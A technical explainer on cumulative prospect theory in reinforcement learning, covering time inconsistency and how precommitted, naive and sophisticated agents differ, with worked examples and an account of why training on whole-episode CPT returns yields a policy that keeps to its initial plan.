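# How reinforcement learners trained on prospect-theory returns act over time: precommitted, naive or sophisticated

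## What are prospect-theory preferences, and what are the three ways of acting on them over time?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, with rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, until the episode ends. The agent chooses its actions by following a policy, which assigns to every state an action or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards from one episode. The result of an action usually depends partly on chance, so one policy can produce many different returns, some more likely than others, and whoever trains the agent has to decide which distributions of returns are better.

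The standard way to compare policies is by their mean return, which ignores risk. A policy that always earns 100 ties with one that earns 10,000 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Designers who want an agent to treat risk more as people do can score its returns with cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a psychological model of choice under risk from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). CPT values outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and distorts cumulative probabilities. Applied to a reinforcement learner's returns, it is a trajectory-level objective, meaning that it scores the distribution of whole-episode returns instead of summing scores for single steps.

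The plan with the highest CPT score at the start of an episode can score lower than an alternative when the agent applies the same formula again halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency, and they distinguish three kinds of agent by how they respond to it. A precommitted agent carries out the plan that was best at the start, whatever it would prefer later. A naive agent makes a new best plan at each state and wrongly assumes each time that it will keep to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will actually do later and chooses its best current action given that prediction. All three can have the same CPT preference, so knowing that an agent was trained on CPT returns is not enough to tell how it will act over time.

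### How cumulative prospect theory scores a gamble

Expected utility theory, the older model in economics, scores a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Tversky and Kahneman instead valued outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money a person had before the gamble, and replaced the probabilities with decision weights.

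The value function v converts an outcome x, measured from the reference point, into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

Exponents below 1 mean that the second thousand dollars gained or lost matters less than the first. A λ above 1 makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money over three sessions each. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

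The weighting function for gains has the form

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61. The function for losses, w⁻, has the same form with 0.69 in place of 0.61. Both leave impossibility at 0 and certainty at 1 and bend everything in between. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, an even chance about 0.42 and an 80% chance about 0.61. The curve is steep near both ends and rather flat in the middle, so that raising the chance of a prize from 0.9 to 1, or from 0 to 0.1, matters more than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4.

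The students' choices show how this affects attitudes to risk. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 the same as a sure $14, nearly three times its mean, but valued a 95% chance at only $78. A 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance was only as bad as a sure loss of $84. So people tend to take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to avoid risks when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

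The word "cumulative" refers to what the weighting function acts on. In the original prospect theory of 1979 it acted on the probability of each outcome separately. That version can rank a gamble above another that is plainly better, and it is hard to extend to gambles with many outcomes. CPT applies the function to the tails of the distribution instead, and takes differences:

weight of a gain x = w⁺(chance of x or better) − w⁺(chance of better than x)

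weight of a loss x = w⁻(chance of x or worse) − w⁻(chance of worse than x)

The CPT value V of the gamble is the sum, over all outcomes, of weight times v(x). The best and worst outcomes fall on the steep part of the probability weighting curve near zero, so when they are rare they get more weight than their probability. Outcomes in the middle usually get less. The cumulative version is the natural choice for reinforcement learners because their returns can take hundreds of values.

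Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the formula with one roll of a die, where an even number wins that many dollars and an odd number loses that many. Each face has a probability of 0.167. With the median parameters, the weights are 0.239 for winning $6, 0.097 for winning $4 and 0.085 for winning $2, and 0.231 for losing $5, 0.119 for losing $3 and 0.105 for losing $1. The weighted values of the gains add up to about 1.64 and those of the losses to about −3.08, so the game's value is −1.44. An agent with these preferences declines to play, although the game earns 50 cents on average. It declines because of loss aversion, since the value would be slightly positive with λ set to 1.

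Barberis (2009) stresses in *A Model of Casino Gambling* that the weights describe how much an outcome matters to the choice, not how likely the person believes it is. A person who evaluates a 0.001 chance of $5,000 knows that the chance is 0.001. Likewise, a trained agent could predict every frequency in its environment correctly and still choose as CPT prescribes, and more data about the environment would not remove the distortion.

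The particular numbers are less reliable than the shape. Tversky and Kahneman report that their weighting formula fits reasonably well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or neglect them entirely. A designer can pick other parameters, but the median values for people are convenient for worked examples.

### Why the best plan changes along the way

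An example environment has two decisions. At state A, the agent can take a sure 800, which ends the episode, or enter. Entering leads to state B with probability 0.25; otherwise the episode ends with a return of 0. At B, the agent can take a sure 3000 or gamble on an 80% chance of 4000, with nothing if it loses. The reference point stays at a return of 0, so no outcome is a loss and loss aversion has no effect.

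Seen from A, there are three plans to compare, leaving aside plans that randomise:

- Take the 800. The value is v(800) = 358.7.
- Enter, and take the sure 3000 at B. This is a 0.25 chance of 3000, so the value is w⁺(0.25) × v(3000) = 0.29074 × 1147.8, or about 333.7.
- Enter, and gamble at B. The chance of winning 4000 is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so the value is w⁺(0.20) × v(4000) = 0.26076 × 1478.5, or about 385.5.

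Entering with the intention to gamble scores highest. If the agent enters and reaches B, the 3000 becomes certain and gets its full value of 1147.8. The gamble is an 80% chance of 4000, worth 0.60744 × 1478.5, or about 898.1. An agent that scores its options again at B therefore prefers the sure 3000.

At A, the agent already knew that it might reach B and knew the odds, and at B it uses the same formula with the same parameters. Its preference changes because the two options fall on a different part of the weighting curve. The value of 3000 is 0.776 times the value of 4000, so the agent prefers the gamble whenever the weight on 4000 is more than 0.776 times the weight on 3000. That ratio is about 0.90 (0.261/0.291) from A and 0.607 (0.607/1) at B, although the ratio of the true probabilities is 0.8 in both places. Going from certainty to an 80% chance reduces the decision weight by almost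 0.4, whereas going from a 25% chance to a 20% chance reduces it by only 0.03.

Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and Tversky and Kahneman count it among the major violations of expected utility theory. They found a similar effect among 156 money managers, who chose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. When one option paid $25,000 whatever the index did, 68% chose it over a bet that could pay $75,000 but could also pay nothing. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 payment from both options in the range of index values where both had paid it. Neither option was then certain, and 77% chose the bet that could pay $75,000. The managers made these choices side by side, with nothing happening in between. Their answers are evidence for the kind of preference that generates time inconsistency, but they don't show how the same people would behave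 if they had to make a plan and later decide whether to follow it.

The change in preference between A and B in the example comes entirely from the probability weighting. If we replace w⁺(p) with p and keep the curved value function, any plan that goes through B is worth 0.25 times as much at A as at B, so the better of two plans at B is also better at A. The gamble wins by 1182.8 to 1147.8 at B and by 295.7 to 286.9 at A. With CPT weights, the values at A and B no longer differ by a common factor, because the weight of a 0.20 chance is 0.261, while the weight of 0.25 times the weight of 0.8 is only 0.177. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) explains that, in general, the best continuation depends on where the agent evaluates it because the CPT value is not linear in the probabilities.

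Losing this is inconvenient for reinforcement learning because many of the standard algorithms rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the remainder of the problem. The principle lets an algorithm solve a long problem piece by piece, starting from the end. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) describes how, when the principle fails, the policy that is optimal from the start differs from the policies that are optimal from later states, so "optimal" no longer identifies a single policy.

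Probability weighting is one of several sources of time inconsistency. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, list others, including discounting at a rate that varies with delay, objectives that penalise variance, and preferences with a parameter that changes with the state. A shifting reference point is an example of the last kind. If the agent at B began to treat anything less than 3000 as a loss, its preferences would change for a reason unrelated to w. In the example the reference point stays at 0, which isolates the effect of the weighting.

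In this report, re-evaluating at a later state means applying CPT to the return of the whole episode, including any reward the agent has already collected, given that it has reached that state. This makes no difference at B, because the agent has collected nothing yet. In longer problems, an agent can re-evaluate this way only if its state includes the reward so far.

### One preference, three agents

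The distinction between the types is older than prospect theory and arose in a setting without risk. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives pleasures less weight the further off they are. Strotz showed that the consumer will still prefer the original plan at every later date only if the discount rate is constant. Otherwise, the consumer will generally not follow the plan that is best today.

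People who don't notice the conflict keep abandoning their plans, and Strotz called them spendthrifts. People who do notice it can precommit, by ruling out future choices or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz, for example, chose to receive a nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments and gave up the interest. Alternatively, they can adopt what Strotz called consistent planning and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

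Later authors usually trace the classification for choice under risk to Machina's (1989) *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. Barberis describes the same three kinds of gambler and matches each to one of Machina's types. Hu and Zhou define the types exactly for CPT in the problem of when to stop gambling, and their definitions carry over to any episode of finite length. V(s, plan) denotes the CPT value of the whole return, given that the agent is in state s and follows the plan from there.

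- The precommitted agent finds the plan that maximises V at the start state. In every later state it takes the action that this plan prescribes.
- The naive agent finds, in each state s that it reaches, the plan that maximises V(s, plan). It takes the first action of that plan. In the next state it solves the problem again from scratch.
- The sophisticated agent begins with the last decision and settles what it would do there. Then it moves back one decision at a time, and in each state picks the action that maximises V given the later choices it has already settled.

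The sophisticated agent in effect plays a game in which the players are the agent at different times. Its policy is an equilibrium of that game, which means the agent cannot improve its score by changing its action at any single state, given what it will do afterwards.

These procedures lead to different behaviour in the two-decision example. The precommitted agent enters and, if it reaches B, gambles. The naive agent enters with the same intention, but takes the 3000 if it reaches B. The sophisticated agent predicts at A that it would take the 3000 at B. Entering is therefore worth 333.7 to it, while the sure 800 is worth 358.7, so it takes the 800.

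| Agent | Action at A | Action at B | Return | Mean return | CPT value seen from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | enters | gambles | 4000 with probability 0.20, otherwise 0 | 800 | 385.5 |
| Naive | enters | takes 3000 | 3000 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 750 | 333.7 |
| Sophisticated | takes 800 | does not reach B | 800 | 800 | 358.7 |

The comparison uses deterministic plans; a policy that randomises at A can score slightly higher than 385.5.

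The naive agent ends up carrying out the plan that it ranked last at A, even though at each step it followed the plan that looked best at the time. Its scores can be converted back into sure returns. At A, the agent values entering and gambling as much as a certain return of about 868, so it passes up the 800. By the same formula, also applied at A, the plan it actually carries out is worth only about 737 to it, which is less than the 800 it passed up.

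The mean returns rank the agents differently from the CPT values. The precommitted and the sophisticated agent both average 800, but one wins 4000 in a fifth of its episodes and the other collects 800 every time. They tie only because of the numbers chosen for this problem. No other agent with deterministic plans can beat the precommitted agent in the last column, because the precommitted agent maximises the quantity reported there. The order of the other two agents can differ from problem to problem.

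Parts of this pattern hold in general. At the first decision, the naive agent solves the same problem as the precommitted agent and acts the same way, provided they break ties between plans identically. At the last decision, the naive agent acts like the sophisticated agent because there are no later choices to anticipate. All three agents can therefore behave differently from one another only when there are at least two decisions, which is the number in the example.

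Lesmana and Pun describe the precommitted agent as aware of the inconsistency and choosing to stick to its plan anyway, while Hu and Zhou, summarising earlier work, describe it as ignoring the issue. The agent behaves the same way under both descriptions, and for a trained program it is better to define the type by behaviour, since it is hard to say what it would mean for a fixed policy to be aware of a conflict between its plans. The precommitted policy is often called "globally optimal" in control theory, and Lesmana and Pun use "dynamically optimal" for the naive policy, which is put together from the first steps of successive plans.

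People disagree about which of these agents is rational. Strotz thought it was not rational to stick to an old plan merely because it was once the best, if a better one is available now. In the example, an agent at B with a free choice should therefore take the 3000. Barberis reports an objection from Machina that an agent scoring its options afresh at B ignores a risk it has already borne, the 75% chance of ending with nothing, even though that risk did not materialise. On this view, the gamble at B is still part of a 20% chance of 4000 and should keep the value it had as such. The agent then has no reason to change its mind at B, and the reversal is an error in how it evaluates what remains.

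The disagreement is about whether risks already borne should count when evaluating what is left. If they should, precommitment needs no special device, because the agent at B keeps using the score from A. If they should not, the agent will want to deviate and should plan for this in advance. Lesmana and Pun argue for sophisticated policies on practical grounds, because such a policy survives re-evaluation at later states, while the globally optimal one is optimal only at the initial time and state. This seems right for an agent that will re-evaluate and cannot bind itself. The argument has little force for an agent that never re-evaluates, since following the sophisticated policy would give it 358.7 when it could have had 385.5.

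### The same reversal over five bets

The previous example has only two decisions and hand-picked numbers. Barberis studies a longer problem in which the reversal is hard to avoid. A casino offers a gambler up to five bets in a row, each with an even chance of winning or losing $10. The gambler can leave after any bet. The gambler bases each decision on the CPT value of total winnings on leaving, with the reference point fixed at the amount of money they arrived with.

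A loss-averse person would turn down any one of these bets on its own, but the evening as a whole can still be attractive because the gambler can choose when to leave. For a value exponent of 0.95, a weighting parameter of 0.5 and a λ of 1.5, the best plan before going in is roughly to keep betting while ahead and to leave as soon as losses begin to accumulate. This plan keeps the possible loss small and leaves a slim chance of winning all five bets. The gambler goes in because the weighting function gives that slim chance extra weight.

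Once inside, a naive gambler does roughly the opposite, stopping after some wins but betting on after losses for as long as the casino allows.

The fifth bet after four wins shows the cause most clearly. The gambler is then $40 ahead, and one more bet leads to $50 or $30. Seen from the door, five wins in a row have a probability of 1/32, and four wins in a row have a probability of 1/16. Planning to place the fifth bet is better than planning to stop at $40 if

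w⁺(1/32) × [v(50) − v(30)] > w⁺(1/16) × [v(40) − v(30)]

With Tversky and Kahneman's median values for gains, the left side is about 1.17 and the right side about 0.85, so the plan is to bet. When the gambler has actually won four times, the chance of finishing with $50 has risen from 1/32 to 1/2, and the $40 is certain. The comparison becomes

w⁺(1/2) × [v(50) − v(30)] against v(40) − v(30)

which comes to about 4.76 against 5.75, and the gambler stops. The weighting function had inflated a probability of 0.031 to a weight of 0.103, and it now shrinks a probability of 0.5 to a weight of 0.42. Barberis shows that stopping at this point wins for every value exponent and every weighting parameter strictly between 0 and 1 that the model admits.

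A similar mechanism applies to losses. Before the first bet, a large loss is improbable and therefore overweighted, so the gambler plans to avoid any path that leads to it. After a few losses, it is no longer improbable and no longer gets extra weight. Because the value function also flattens out for larger losses, another bet looks like a reasonable chance to get back towards even.

To test how much this depends on the parameters, Barberis repeats the analysis for 8,000 combinations of the value exponent, the weighting parameter and λ. A naive gambler enters the casino in 1,813 of them. In 1,021 of those, the gambler enters planning to leave when losing, but in every one of these cases does roughly the reverse once inside. In the other 792, the gambler plans to stay longer when losing than when winning, and more or less does so. Most of these 792 cases lie far from the estimates for real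 people, with much flatter value functions, weaker loss aversion or much less probability weighting. At the median estimates, a gambler would decline the five-bet casino but would enter one that offered at least 26 bets.

A sophisticated gambler who cannot commit works backwards from the last bet and foresees staying too long when losing and leaving too early when winning. The evening would then carry a small chance of a large loss, which probability weighting makes especially unattractive. This gambler enters in only 753 of the 8,000 cases, none near the median estimates. A gambler who can commit enters in the same 1,813 cases as the naive one, with the same plan, and follows it.

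Finding the precommitted plan takes more computation than finding the sophisticated one. Bellman's principle fails, so Barberis cannot work backward from the last bet. Instead, he lists every possible plan for the evening, works out the distribution of winnings under each, and compares their CPT values.

Carrying out the plan also requires some device, at least for a person who is tempted to deviate. Barberis gives the example of a gambler who brings a small amount of cash and leaves the bank card at home, so that a run of losses ends the evening even if the gambler wants to go on. It is harder to think of a device that would keep a winning gambler at the table. Barberis suggests that casinos may supply one themselves by giving vouchers for free meals and rooms to people who are ahead.

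## Why does training on whole-episode returns produce a policy that keeps to its first plan?

Barberis could find the precommitted gambler's plan by listing every possible plan for the evening, because five bets allow a manageable number. In most environments there are too many plans to list, so a reinforcement learner searches instead. It starts with some policy, tries it for a batch of episodes, changes it slightly in a direction that should raise the CPT value of the return, and repeats. That value belongs to the whole episode as seen from its start, which is the quantity the precommitted agent maximises. If the search succeeds, the learner therefore ends up with the precommitted plan almost by definition. It is less obvious how this affects a single decision late in an episode or how reliably the search succeeds, and both depend on what happens in a single update.

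### One round of training

The most direct method comes from Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. θ stands for the list of parameters, and J(θ) for the CPT value of the return that the policy produces with them. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction of change in θ that raises J fastest. One round of training estimates this direction and takes a small step along it:

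1. Run the current policy for n full episodes and record the returns. Each episode begins in a state drawn from the start-state distribution, which fixes how often training episodes begin in each state.
2. Convert the returns into values of gains and losses, and sort them. The sorted list is an estimate of the policy's return distribution.
3. Run the policy for another m episodes, and use the sorted list to compute a weight φ for the return of each one.
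4. For each of these m episodes, find the change in θ that would make the actions taken in it more probable, and multiply it by φ. Average the results and move θ a small step in that direction.

The next round starts again with fresh episodes from the changed policy. The justification for step 4 is a theorem about the gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ φ(R(τ)) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here τ is an episode, R(τ) is its return, and the sum runs over all steps t of the episode. The agent takes action aₜ at step t and can base it on the history hₜ, which consists of the current state and the earlier states, actions and rewards. The policy's probability of taking that action is π_θ(aₜ | hₜ), so ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the change in θ that makes the action more probable. E is the average over episodes generated by the current policy.

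The weight of a return x is

φ(x) = ∫₀^{u⁺(x)} w⁺′( P(u⁺(R) > z) ) dz − ∫₀^{u⁻(x)} w⁻′( P(u⁻(R) > z) ) dz

If x is a gain, u⁺(x) is its value v(x) and u⁻(x) is 0. If x is a loss, u⁺(x) is 0 and u⁻(x) is the absolute value of v(x). In the first integral, z runs from 0 to u⁺(x). P(u⁺(R) > z) is the probability that an episode under the current policy ends with a gain worth more than z, and w⁺′ is the slope of the probability weighting curve at that probability. The second integral does the same for losses.

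The two-decision example from the previous section shows where the formula comes from. The possible returns are 0, 800, 3000 and 4000, and the CPT value of any policy can be written as a staircase:

V = 358.7 × w⁺(chance of at least 800) + 789.1 × w⁺(chance of at least 3000) + 330.7 × w⁺(chance of 4000)

The numbers 789.1 and 330.7 are the increases in value from 800 to 3000 and from 3000 to 4000. If a change in the policy raises one of the three chances a little, the matching term grows by its increase in value, times the slope of w⁺ at the current chance, times the change in that chance. An episode that returns 3000 counts towards the chances of at least 800 and at least 3000, so its weight φ(3000) is 358.7 times the slope at the first chance plus 789.1 times the slope at the second. Lepel and Barakat prove the theorem along these lines for any finite set of returns, then use a standard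 identity to turn changes in the chances into changes in the probabilities of actions.

Without probability weighting, and with v(x) = x, the weight φ(x) is x, and the procedure is REINFORCE, a textbook algorithm that maximises the mean return. Training on CPT returns thus changes only the weight that the algorithm gives to an episode's actions.

In simulations with one decision, Lepel and Barakat found that the trained policy chose a sure gain of 2 over an even chance of 5 or nothing. With the signs reversed and the parameters unchanged, it chose an even chance of losing 5 or nothing over a sure loss of 2. CPT predicts that people will make these same choices. A policy trained on the mean return made the opposite choice both times, and one trained on an exponential utility function chose the sure outcome both times. These results are evidence that the updates find the choice with the higher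 CPT value. They cannot show which type of agent the updates produce, because precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents act alike when they face only one decision.

### The earlier method without gradients

An earlier method for training on CPT returns does not use the gradient theorem. Prashanth L.A., Jie and colleagues presented it in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015, published at a machine-learning conference in 2016), which they believed was the first work to combine CPT with reinforcement learning. They treated the episode as a black box because Bellman's principle fails for a CPT objective.

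Their method has an inner and an outer stage. The inner stage estimates a policy's CPT value by running the policy many times, sorting the returns and applying the CPT formula as if the sample frequencies were the true probabilities. The outer stage shifts each parameter up or down by a small amount δ, chosen by coin toss, then runs the inner stage on the shifted policy and on the policy with every shift reversed. The parameters then move toward whichever policy scored higher. This way of estimating a slope from two noisy measurements is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), and engineers had long used it to tune simulations.

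Estimating a CPT value takes more data than estimating a mean, because the weighting curve is so steep near 0 and 1 that small errors in the frequency of rare returns can change the estimate a lot. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes about four times as many samples. For a CPT estimate with Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61, the bound proved by Prashanth L.A. and colleagues implies about ten times as many. The estimate is also biased in finite samples, and dividing by a small δ magnifies the bias, so the number of episodes has to grow as δ shrinks.

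They tested the method on simulated traffic lights, using Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and taking the delays under a fixed timetable as the reference point. After 200 rounds of training, they ran each controller 100 times. The one trained on CPT scored highest on the CPT criterion, as one would hope, since it was trained on that criterion. It was followed by one trained with the value function but without probability weighting, and then by one trained on mean delay. The simulation included no people, so the result doesn't show whether drivers would have been happier.

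SPSA compares two shifted policies and gets a single number per round, however many parameters there are, whereas the gradient theorem gives information about every parameter from the same episodes. In Lepel and Barakat's bounds, the number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In their grid worlds, the advantage over SPSA increased with the size of the grid. Researchers have also trained deep networks on whole-episode CPT values. In *Deep CPT-RL* (2021), a simulated robot trained this way to move through a crowd had fewer bad outcomes than one trained on mean reward, and its best performance was only slightly lower.

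These methods differ in accuracy and in how much computation they need, but they all score a policy by the distribution of its whole-episode returns. This affects the decisions the policy makes late in an episode.

### How a late action gets its credit

The gradient formula multiplies the terms for every action in an episode by the same weight, φ(R(τ)). This weight depends on the return distribution over all episodes, including those that ended before reaching the state where the action is taken. No term evaluates the options at B for an agent that is already there.

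To see the effect, take a policy that always enters and then, at B, gambles half the time and takes the 3000 the other half. From A, the chance of 4000 is 0.10 and the chance of at least 3000 is 0.225. Suppose an update makes gambling at B one percentage point more likely. The chance of 4000 rises by 0.002 and the chance of at least 3000 falls by 0.0005. The slopes of the weighting curve at the two chances are 0.914 and 0.598, so the CPT value changes by about

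0.002 × 0.914 × 330.7 − 0.0005 × 0.598 × 1147.8 = 0.60 − 0.34 = +0.26

and training makes the policy gamble more. For an agent that starts at B with the same even split, the chances are 0.4 and 0.9. The same change in the policy would then alter the CPT value by about −1.7. The sign flips because the weighting curve is much steeper at 0.9 than at 0.225, so that a small reduction in a high chance of at least 3000 costs a great deal.

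When training starts from A, the agent therefore learns to act at B on the curve's slopes as they are at A. Machina argues that people should do the same because of the risks they have already borne. The learner does it because the algorithm keeps the episodes that ended with nothing in the same sorted list as all the others, even when the agent gets to B.

At run time the agent looks up the policy's action for B, or computes it with the trained network, and takes it. If the parameters maximise J, this is the action in the best plan from A, so the agent is precommitted.

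### The local utility function

The weight φ also has a meaning in economics, which helps describe the trained policy's behaviour more precisely. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, asked how much of expected utility theory still holds if people violate its central axiom, independence. This axiom requires that a person who prefers gamble A to gamble B still prefers A after both are mixed with the same third gamble. It makes the value of a gamble linear in the probabilities, and CPT violates it.

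Machina's answer relies on the fact that a smooth curve looks straight from close up. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, explains that if V changes smoothly with the probabilities, then near any distribution F₀ it behaves almost like an expected utility:

V(F) − V(F₀) ≈ E_F[U(x; F₀)] − E_F₀[U(x; F₀)]

E_F is the average when x has distribution F. U(x; F₀), the local utility function at F₀, ranks small departures from F₀ correctly and generally changes when F₀ does.

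For CPT, the local utility function at a policy's return distribution is φ, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices. *A Correspondence Theorem Between Expected Utility and Smooth Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Zilcha, 1986) gives the local utility function for rank-dependent utility, a model that distorts cumulative probabilities but has no reference point. That function has the same form as the gain part of φ, which adds up the slope of the weighting function at every level of value below x. Machina's original analysis assumed a strong kind of smoothness (Fréchet differentiability) that rank-dependent preferences lack. According to *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries* (Machina, 2000), Chew, Karni and Safra showed in 1987 that most of the basic results need only a weaker kind. The weaker kind is enough here because the argument below only requires V to have a slope along a straight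 line between two distributions.

Suppose that a policy π* has the highest CPT value among all policies that may randomise and may use the whole history. Call its return distribution F*, and let F be the return distribution of any other policy. An agent could toss a biased coin before the episode and follow the other policy with a small probability ε. This produces the distribution (1 − ε)F* + εF, which some policy in the class can also produce. For small ε, its CPT value is approximately

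V(F*) + ε × ( E_F[φ] − E_F*[φ] )

with φ computed at F*. If the other policy had a higher average φ, the mixture would beat π* for small enough ε, although π* was supposed to be the best. So no policy has a higher average φ than π*. In other words, the best CPT policy also maximises an ordinary expected utility, provided that we compute φ at the optimum and then hold it fixed. Chew and colleagues prove a general version of this result by the same kind of contradiction, for problems in which the expected-utility maximiser has a single best distribution to choose.

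Expected utility obeys Bellman's principle, so at every state that π* reaches, the rest of the policy must maximise the average φ of the whole return, given what has happened so far. An agent that re-evaluated its options at B with this fixed φ would have no reason to change its plan. It would change its plan only if it applied CPT afresh at B, which amounts to replacing the utility function partway through the episode.

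We can check this at B in the example. Under the plan "enter and gamble", the return is 4000 with probability 0.20 and otherwise 0. The chance of exceeding any level of value below 1478.5 is therefore 0.20, and the slope of the weighting curve there is 0.632. So φ(x) is 0.632 × v(x) for all returns up to 4000. The factor 0.632 applies to both options and cancels, leaving the comparison without probability weighting from the previous section. In that comparison the gamble is worth 1182.8 and the 3000 is worth 1147.8, so the gamble is preferred, whereas a fresh CPT evaluation at B favours the 3000.

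The local utility function φ depends on the return distribution, and therefore on both the policy and the odds, so it isn't a hidden utility function that the agent carries from one environment to another. If entering always led to B, for example, the best deterministic plan would be to take the 3000, and φ for that plan would have a different shape. During training, φ changes after every update, so the algorithm has to re-estimate it each round.

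### Why the best plan may involve chance

The plan fails the same test at A, even though it has the highest CPT value of the three deterministic plans. With φ proportional to v, taking the sure 800 scores 358.7, while entering and gambling scores 0.20 × 1478.5 = 295.7. The plan therefore cannot be the best one if the agent may randomise, and a learner following the gradient would begin to take the 800 occasionally.

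If the agent enters with probability q and always gambles at B, its CPT value is

V(q) = w⁺(0.2q) × 1119.8 + w⁺(1 − 0.8q) × 358.7

where 1119.8 is the difference in value between 4000 and 800. At q = 1 this is 385.5. It peaks at a q of about 0.86, where it is about 388. By entering less often, the agent reduces the chance of 4000 from 0.20 to 0.172, but the weight of that chance falls only from 0.261 to 0.242. In exchange, the chance of getting at least 800 rises from 0.20 to 0.312, and its weight rises from 0.261 to 0.325. The agent loses about 20.5 in the one term and gains about 23 in the other.

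At the new optimum, φ has adjusted so that both actions at A score the same, as they must if the agent is to mix them:

| | φ under "always enter, then gamble" | φ when entering with probability 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of 800 | 227 | 190 |
| Return of 3000 | 725 | 727 |
| Return of 4000 | 934 | 951 |
| Average at A if it enters | 187 | 190 |
| Average at B if it gambles | 747 | 761 |

A fresh evaluation at B still favours the gamble, by 761 to 727, so the randomised optimum also keeps to a choice that this evaluation would overturn.

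The improvement in this example is small, but it can be larger in others. Lepel and Barakat construct a problem with a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 1.5 or nothing with equal chances. With a weighting function that is very steep up to a probability of 0.1, the sure reward has a CPT value of 1 and the gamble has one of about 1.08. Choosing the gamble a fifth of the time and the sure reward otherwise has a value of about 1.19. Under expected utility, a mixture could not be worth more than its best part, because its value would be the weighted average of the values of its parts. The value function in their example is linear, so the whole advantage comes from the probability weighting.

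Similarly, *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) reports earlier work on casino gambling showing that a gambler who may toss coins can reach a strictly higher CPT value than any gambler who decides only from past wins and losses.

A randomised plan also gives the agent another chance to depart from the plan, just after the random draw. Suppose the draw at A selects the 800. An agent that scored its options again at that point would enter instead, because entering and gambling is worth 385.5 and the 800 is worth only 358.7. The trained policy takes whichever action it draws, without scoring the options again. It can therefore act differently in identical episodes, and appear to change its plan, while still keeping to its first one.

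### Where the resemblance to a precommitted agent stops

The argument so far assumed that training finds the policy with the highest CPT value. Lepel and Barakat prove only that, with shrinking steps and growing batches, and under some smoothness conditions, the parameters approach the set of stationary points, where the gradient is zero. This set includes the best policy, but it can also include policies that only beat their close neighbours. Prashanth L.A. and colleagues obtain the same kind of guarantee for the older method, and Bäuerle and Vasileiadis (2026) do so in *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* for the related task of training a policy to produce a prescribed distribution of returns.

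This matters even in the two-decision example, because always taking the 800 is a local maximum. Suppose the policy would gamble at B. Its CPT value is 358.7 if it never enters, about 354 if it enters in 3% of episodes and about 356 at 10%, and from there it climbs to 388. The value dips at first because the 800 stops being certain as soon as the agent sometimes enters, and the weighting curve is very steep just below certainty. A learner that starts out entering in fewer than about 3% of episodes and follows the exact gradient will enter less and less, and end up taking the 800. The sophisticated agent also takes the 800, but it does so because it predicts that it would take the 3000 at B. The learner makes no such prediction and would gamble at B, but it takes the 800 because it is stuck at the local maximum.

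The smoothness conditions exclude the weighting curve from the previous section as it stands, because its slope is infinite at 0 and at 1. Lepel and Barakat suggest cutting a small piece off each end of the curve and rescaling the rest:

w_c(p) = [ w(c + (1 − 2c)p) − w(c) ] / [ w(1 − c) − w(c) ]

with c as the size of the cut. The resulting agent has slightly different preferences, mostly about very rare outcomes. For a cut of 0.01, the local maximum at the 800 is still there.

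The learner is also limited by the policies it can represent. The local-utility argument needs a class that contains every mixture of its members, such as the class of all randomised policies that can use the whole history. Policies that use the current state, the time and the reward so far are already enough. Practical learners often have less information than this. In their experiments, Lepel and Barakat gave the networks at most one earlier state besides the current one. Such a learner can at most find the best plan that its inputs allow. If two histories give it the same inputs, it has to treat them alike, even where the precommitted agent would act differently.

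Even a perfect search leaves some behaviour undetermined. The CPT value depends only on the distribution of returns, so training doesn't favour either of two policies that produce the same distribution. This matters most in states that the policy doesn't visit. If the agent always takes the 800, no episode passes through B, so the action it would take there has no effect on J and its gradient is zero. The policy's behaviour at B then comes from its initial parameters, early training or the network's generalisation from similar states. Someone who placed the trained agent at B would learn little about its plan, because the plan didn't include what to do there.

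A human precommitter notices a conflict and acts on it, like Barberis's gambler who leaves the bank card at home. The trained policy neither has nor needs such a device. The gambler is tempted at B because a new evaluation ranks the options differently, and a fixed policy makes no new evaluation. We can compute the new scores from outside, but they don't affect the policy's choice of action. The policy keeps to its plan because its designers score it only from the start of the episode and then leave it unchanged. A designer would remove that protection by adding a planner that applies CPT again at B, or by continuing to train the policy on episodes that start there, and nothing in the policy would prevent the change.

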